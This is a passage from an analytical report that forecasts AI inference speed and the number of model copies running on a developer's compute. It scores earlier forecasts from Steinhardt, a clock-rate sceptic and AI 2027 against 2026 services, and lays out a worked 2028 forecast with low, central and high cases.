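The last case uses the half-and-half split between thinking and experiments that follows from a ρ of 0. Even then, more than a third of the chips do something else. Higher shares are possible briefly, for instance between the end of a training run and the start of the next large experiments. A developer could also stop serving customers and put everything into research, but it would then need another way to pay for its chips.

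Published usage figures can mislead because a model's share of tokens can differ from its share of chips. If the newest model generates 20% of a developer's tokens, and each of those tokens takes four times as much chip time as a token from the older models, the newest model uses 50% of the chips that serve customers. A model's share of revenue can be just as far off if profit margins differ between models. The forecaster should convert each figure into chip-hours before using it.

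If a new system were taking over a developer's compute, the public would see the developer withdraw older models within weeks, end discounts for delayed work and tighten the limits on its cheaper services. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still selling older models beside their newest ones, and OpenAI still offered batch processing of GPT-6.2 Astra at half price. OpenAI was also winding down Flex, an older half-price service, but it had introduced the two-hour and eight-hour discounts for newer models, so it seems to have been changing its products rather than ending discounts because of a compute shortage.

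## A worked forecast, and how earlier forecasts did

Before 2026, several forecasters estimated how fast future AI systems would run. Today's services are fast enough, and well enough documented, that we can check those estimates. Most of the errors each resulted from a single assumption, so a new forecast can avoid them.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt forecast how fast large language models would run in 2030. He first timed the models of the day by asking each one to count upwards and cutting it off after a set number of tokens. He then fitted a line to the times to separate generation speed from the fixed wait before an answer starts. In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens per minute, or 8.2 per second, which almost exactly matched his human baseline of 380 words per minute.

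His median forecast for 2030 was five times human pace, or about 42 tokens per second. The middle half of his probability distribution ran from 0.5 to 20 times human pace. He expected larger models to slow services down and better chips and software to speed them up, and could not tell which effect would be larger. He chose five partly because he thought users would gain little from higher speeds.

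The table shows the speeds of 2026 services relative to his baseline. The figure for Claude Fable 5 follows from Er's statement that Ultrafast is 11 times as fast.

| Service in 2026 | Tokens per second | Times human pace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 54 | 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, standard | 68 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | up to 134 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 300 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 89 |

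Standard services are already slightly faster than his median for 2030. His timings also show that GPT-4's users got 8 tokens per second in April 2023 and about 12 in June, far below Erdil's ceiling of 56. The standard speed of OpenAI's leading model has since risen by a factor of four to seven, which is more than a guess of "a few tens" for 2023 would suggest.

For customers willing to pay five times as much per operation, Steinhardt forecast 125 times human pace, or about 1,050 tokens per second. No leading model runs that fast yet, but the forecast has four years left and the speed looks achievable. His price looks too low. He assumed that k times the cost buys k² times the speed, so 2.5 times the speed should cost 1.6 times as much, and eight times the speed 2.8 times as much. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice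 as much for up to 2.5 times the speed. Harris reports that GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode costs six times as much as Standard and runs up to eight times as fast. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough check on costs, but SemiAnalysis's benchmarks show the same steep rise in cost at high speeds.

The cause is communication latency, which his rule leaves out. Steinhardt estimated that GPT-3 would run at least 30 times as fast on 576 A100s as on one eight-chip machine. Eight A100s need 21 milliseconds to read GPT-3's 350 gigabytes, so a thirtyfold gain would mean about 1,400 tokens per second. Erdil's formula, which includes latency, gives a top speed of 148 tokens per second on the newer H100.

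Steinhardt's comparison of chips contains a smaller mistake. He calculated how fast each chip could run a copy while keeping its arithmetic units busy, and got a speed twelve times lower for the H100 than for the A100. But he used the H100's 8-bit arithmetic rate and the A100's 16-bit rate. With 16-bit rates for both, the drop is threefold. This drop doesn't affect the top speed, which is 15% higher on the H100 in Erdil's fuller model.

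Last, Steinhardt forecast that the compute used to train a leading model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of thinking at human pace, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. He started from GPT-3's 3,400 years, then multiplied by four because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size, and by about 100 for growth in training data. (The product is closer to 1.4 million, a small difference compared with the range.) For the factor of 100, he assumed a training run of 10^28 operations, 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's, and made some allowance for a shortage of text.

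A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gives about 230,000 years of thinking, an eighth of the forecast. To reach 1.8 million, a developer would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens. Training runs seem to be growing more slowly than the forecast requires. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), probably no leading company had by then carried out a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in February 2025, though this is very uncertain because developers publish so little. If the largest run of 2030 used only a hundredth of 10^28 operations, the years of thinking would fall tenfold, assuming the usual split between larger models and more data.

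### A sceptic's forecast from clock rates

When GPT-3 was still the standard example of a large model, one sceptic doubted that later models would think much faster, because speed of thought depends on serial processing, which depends on clock rate, and clock rates had almost stopped rising. The sceptic predicted that production processors would probably not exceed 50 gigahertz even in 2062, so a future "GPT-30" would not be considerably faster than GPT-3.

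The premise about clock rates has held up, as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs ran at 1.45 gigahertz in 2016 and 1.74 in 2022. But the conclusion proved wrong within a few years because it treated clock rate as the limit on generation speed. OpenAI's leading model went from 8 tokens per second in April 2023 to 54 in Standard mode and 750 in Ultrafast. A reply in the same discussion was much more accurate, predicting that easy improvements to hardware and software would take models to at least 100, and perhaps thousands, of forward passes per second.

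### How AI 2027 calculated speed and copies

AI 2027's compute supplement, from April 2025, gives a more detailed forecast. By the end of 2027, it expects the leading AI company to run about a million copies of its best system at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second, on 6% of the company's compute. The calculation has five steps:

1. The company has about 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027, and 6% of that is roughly a million.
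2. It spends this budget on 10,000 specialised chips of its own design. Each has 60 times the silicon of an H100, 200 times the memory bandwidth (720 terabytes per second) and 17.8 terabytes of memory.
3. The system is equivalent to a dense model with 10 trillion weights in early 2027. By the end of the year, better algorithms have shrunk it to 2 trillion.
4. Two extreme cases show what 1,000 of these chips could do with the 10-trillion model at 4 bits. If every chip holds a full set of weights and serves 440 copies, it reads 16 terabytes per step, and 440,000 copies write 45 tokens per second each. If ten chips share each set and serve only ten copies, 1,000 copies write 1,350 tokens per second each.
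5. The company picks a point between the extremes, with about equal preference for speed and for numbers.

The detailed table puts that point at 600,000 copies and 430 tokens per second in the last quarter of 2027. The summary's million copies at 500 words (about 665 tokens) per second would produce 2.6 times as much text as the table supports.

Even the summary's speed arrived early, though only for a select group of customers. In August 2026, 16 months ahead of the forecast date, OpenAI introduced an Ultrafast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens, or about 560 words, per second. The speed came from Cerebras wafers, whereas AI 2027 had based its estimate on an in-house chip that the company would start using in 2027. Its forecast for the wafers was also too low, at 34,000 terabytes per second in 2027 or 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras began shipping wafers with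 about 43,000 terabytes per second.

### Could a million copies run that fast?

A million copies is much harder to achieve than the speed. OpenAI will receive its contracted Cerebras capacity, enough to power about 17,000 wafers, in stages up to 2028, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026). If each wafer runs one copy at a time, that allows about 17,000 copies. Running a million would require each wafer to run about 59 copies at full speed and have room for all their caches.

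GPUs are even further from the target. Running a million copies at 665 tokens per second on a million H100-equivalents requires each H100-equivalent to produce 665 output tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis's May 2026 results for DeepSeek R1, a GB200 produced about 93 output tokens per second, or 37 per H100-equivalent, when each user got 250 tokens per second. AI 2027 therefore requires 18 times the output per H100-equivalent, at more than twice the speed per user, from a model that probably takes much more compute to run.

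AI 2027 does not fully account for communication between chips, but expresses fair confidence that this wouldn't change its curves much. This assumption seems to have made its number of copies too high. Its 10-trillion-parameter model has 250 layers. If 60 ordinary processors shared the model, with four exchanges per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, communication alone would take 13.5 milliseconds per token. That limits a copy to 74 tokens per second, compared with the 230 forecast for early 2027. A chip built as one piece of silicon, like a Cerebras wafer, would have shorter delays, so the forecast is possible only if the company builds such chips in large numbers.

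AI 2027 erred in the other direction on memory, by assuming caches that were too large. It assumes that each of the 440 copies per chip has 25 gigabytes of cache for 20,000 tokens of text, or 1.25 megabytes per token, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for its main cache. With caches that small, the chips could run many more slow copies than AI 2027 calculated, but not many more fast ones.

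### AI 2027's division of compute

AI 2027 also projected how the leading company would divide its compute. In the table, "synthetic data" means text that models generate for training other models.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
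| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The share for AI researchers stays at 6% because more of them would leave too little compute for their experiments. The right split depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Under the economists' formula with a ρ of −0.4, giving experiments almost six times as much compute as thinking makes sense if a chip adds about 480 times as much to today's thinking as to today's experiments. With a ρ of −1, a factor of 34 is enough. If ρ is zero, the two should get equal amounts, so 6% is far too little.

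No company publishes figures that would test this division, but the total is easier to check. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would have 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, or 9% of a world stock of 18 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million. AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, likewise found that compute growth was mostly on pace in 2025, but it did not grade the forecasts of speed or copies. Across all the quantitative predictions it graded, it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as forecast.

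If AI systems arrive later than forecast but hardware arrives on time, more hardware will be available to run each system. At 65% of the forecast pace, the progress expected between April 2025 and December 2027 would take 49 months instead of 32, a delay of 17 months. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. If that growth continued during the delay, the company would have almost six times as much compute when the system arrived, and could run correspondingly more copies.

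The next table brings the forecasts together.

| Forecast | Predicted | Evidence by December 2026 | Assumption behind the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, standard speed in 2030 | 42 tokens per second | 54 to 68 | Users would gain little from higher speed |
| Steinhardt, premium speed in 2030 | 1,050 tokens per second at 5 times the cost | 300 at 6 times the price; 750 for selected customers | No communication latency |
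| Steinhardt, thinking per training run in 2030 | 1.8 million years | About 230,000 for 20 trillion training tokens | Too early to score; needs very large training runs |
| Clock-rate sceptic | Little gain over GPT-3 | Roughly sevenfold in standard service since GPT-4 | Clock rate limits speed |
| AI 2027, speed at the end of 2027 | 430 to 665 tokens per second | 750 for selected customers | Speed would have to wait for an in-house chip |
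| AI 2027, copies at that speed | 600,000 to 1 million | Contracted wafers for about 17,000, at one copy each | Communication would hardly matter |

### The speed of one copy at the end of 2028

Suppose a developer finishes a new system at the end of 2028 that is the same size as DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active, in about 60 layers. R1 is an old model, but its size is public and SemiAnalysis has measured it over a wide range of speeds.

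At 4 bits, the active weights take up 18.5 gigabytes. A B200 reads them in 2.3 milliseconds, so one copy of the model could generate at most 432 tokens per second, or 324 at 75% of peak bandwidth. Running the model on a single chip is hypothetical, because all the weights take up 336 gigabytes and a B200 holds 192.

The simple formula gives a best group size of four or five chips and a top speed of about 950 tokens per second. The fastest B200 result in May 2026 was 309 tokens per second, even with multi-token prediction, so the measured speed is the better starting point for a forecast.

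Each new generation of GPUs increases speed by about 25% to 50%. The low case assumes one further generation at 25%, the central case two at 25% each, and the high case two at 50% each. These assumptions give 390, 480 and 700 tokens per second on GPUs.

Specialised chips run a large model two to three times as fast as GPUs do. The central case assumes 2.5 times and the high case 3 times, while in the low case the developer can't get enough of these chips for the new system. The top speeds are then about 390 tokens per second in the low case, 1,200 in the central case and 2,100 in the high case, or 46, 144 and 248 times human pace. As a check on the method, multiplying the B200's 2026 speed by 2.5 gives 773 tokens per second, close to the 750 that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, though that model's size is unknown.

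The estimate leaves out the near-doubling of speed that TileRT achieved on B200s. Adding that gain to the gain from specialised chips would be a mistake, because both mostly remove the same delays. But if the developer has no specialised chips, software like TileRT could raise the low case from 390 to over 700.

Changes to the model can affect speed as much as a new generation of chips. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. The example avoids this complication by holding the model's size constant.

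### Time saved on whole tasks

The next step compares the new system with a standard service that generates 54 tokens per second. The time saved depends on what share of a task's time goes to generating text at that speed. The central case uses the 88% implied by Cerebras's test on office tasks. The low case uses 60%, which is typical of coding agents that spend a lot of time running tools. The high case uses 93%, slightly below the highest measurements for data analysis, because some of those came from chips that generated text more slowly.

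Amdahl's law then gives speed-ups of 2.1, 6.3 and 10.6. In the central case:

1 / (0.12 + 0.88 × 54/1,200) ≈ 6.3

These figures leave out human review and assume that the new system needs as many tokens per task as the old one. That second assumption can matter a lot. In a test by the software company GitLab, GPT-6 Astra completed a typical coding run in 43% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol and used 43% fewer tokens, so nearly all of the time saved came from the shorter output.

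Astra also solved fewer of GitLab's tasks, 63.3% compared with 76.7%. It was 1.77 times as fast per attempt but only 1.46 times as fast per solved task. A forecast that assumes a new model as well as new chips needs separate estimates of speed, tokens per task and success rate.

### Compute and copies

The forecast uses OpenAI as the example for the developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, when it reached 1.7 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2028, it would reach 14 million if it doubled every year, 46 million if it tripled, and 109 million if it quadrupled.

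Tripling is the central case because fourfold growth can't last long. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a company that keeps growing faster than that takes a larger and larger share of it. Epoch AI warns that the leading developers could be unable to increase their share further within a few years, after which they can grow only as fast as chip production. OpenAI's plans are consistent with the central case. It expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Twelve gigawatts of somewhat more efficient chips would be about 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, compared with 15 million in the central case.

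As in the earlier cases, the new system gets 11% of the total for a limited release, 29% for an ordinary release and 62% if it automates research. That leaves 1.5 million, 13 million or 67 million H100-equivalents, respectively, for running it.

The last input is the number of output tokens per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, another large open model, gives 59 per second with 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, 706 with 25,000, and 2,353 with 8,000. Each copy in this step runs at 50 tokens per second. In the central case:

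13.3 million × 706 / 50 ≈ 190 million copies

Estimates for 2025 suggest that 706 tokens per second per H100-equivalent is reasonable. Epoch AI estimated 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5, or 220 million per second. AI 2027 put the leading company's average compute that year at a million H100-equivalents, with 30% of it used for customers. Dividing the tokens by the customers' share of compute gives about 730 tokens per second per H100-equivalent. Both estimates are rough, so the close agreement is partly luck.

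| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed on GPUs, end of 2028 (tokens per second) | 390 | 480 | 700 |
| Gain from specialised chips | none | 2.5 | 3 |
| Top speed of one copy (tokens per second) | 390 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Generation's share of task time | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| Speed-up on whole tasks | 2.1 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| Developer's compute (million H100-equivalents) | 14 | 46 | 109 |
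| Share that runs the new system | 11% | 29% | 62% |
| Output tokens per second per H100-equivalent | 59 | 706 | 2,353 |
| Copies at 50 tokens per second | 1.8 million | 190 million | 3.2 billion |

Very few of these copies could run at the top speed. At 4 bits, the weights fill eight Cerebras wafers, or about ten with room for caches, so the 17,000 wafers in OpenAI's contract would hold 1,700 sets of weights. They would run 17,000 copies at one per wafer, or 170,000 at ten per wafer, which is still less than a thousandth of the central number. Multiplying the top speed by the total number of copies would therefore greatly overstate the system's output. GPUs could run more copies at an intermediate speed. At the GB200's efficiency on short texts, the central case's compute could run about 2 million copies at 250 tokens per second.

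### Which inputs matter most

To find the most important input, a forecaster can change one at a time and keep the others at their central values.

| Result | Input changed | Result with low input | Result with high input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed (tokens per second) | Newer GPUs | 970 | 1,740 | 1.8 |
| Top speed (tokens per second) | Specialised chips | 480 | 1,450 | 3 |
| Speed-up on whole tasks | Top speed | 4.1 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
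| Speed-up on whole tasks | Generation's share of the time | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Copies (millions) | Share that runs the new system | 71 | 402 | 5.6 |
| Copies (millions) | Developer's compute | 56 | 445 | 8 |
| Copies (millions) | Output per H100-equivalent | 16 | 626 | 40 |

Speed depends more on whether the developer has specialised chips than on how quickly GPUs improve. Elapsed time depends more on the kind of work than on the speed. The number of copies depends most on the length of the texts, which forecasts often leave out. The low value of 59 is probably too pessimistic for agents that keep their caches between steps, so better information about this would narrow the range more than anything else.

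The lowest and highest numbers of copies differ by a factor of about 1,800, but those extremes occur only if all three inputs are low or all three are high. If the inputs vary independently, a more reasonable range comes from taking the logarithm of each input's ratio to its central value, adding the squares and taking the square root. That range is about 10 million to 1 billion copies. It may be too narrow, because a developer whose system can automate research would probably buy more chips.

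### Checks for someone else's forecast

1. Multiply the number of copies by the speed of each, divide by the number of chips, and compare the result with a benchmark at the same speed per user. AI 2027's million copies fail this test.
2. Look for a fixed delay per token. If the formula has none, it will promise almost any speed to an owner with enough chips.
3. Find out who can use the quoted speed and how often they get it. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's announcement of Ultrafast gives no way to tell what share of requests reach 750 tokens per second.
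4. Compare the assumed cost of extra speed with current price lists, including the charge for input.
5. Check that the units match. Common errors are comparing 8-bit rates with 16-bit ones, total weights with active ones, or two different rates of human thought.
6. Ask how long the texts are. Without that figure, the number of copies could be off by a factor of 40.
7. Run the growth rate backwards to a year with known speeds. GPT-4 wrote 8 tokens per second in April 2023, and a method that implies 0.1 or 100 for that date needs a good explanation.
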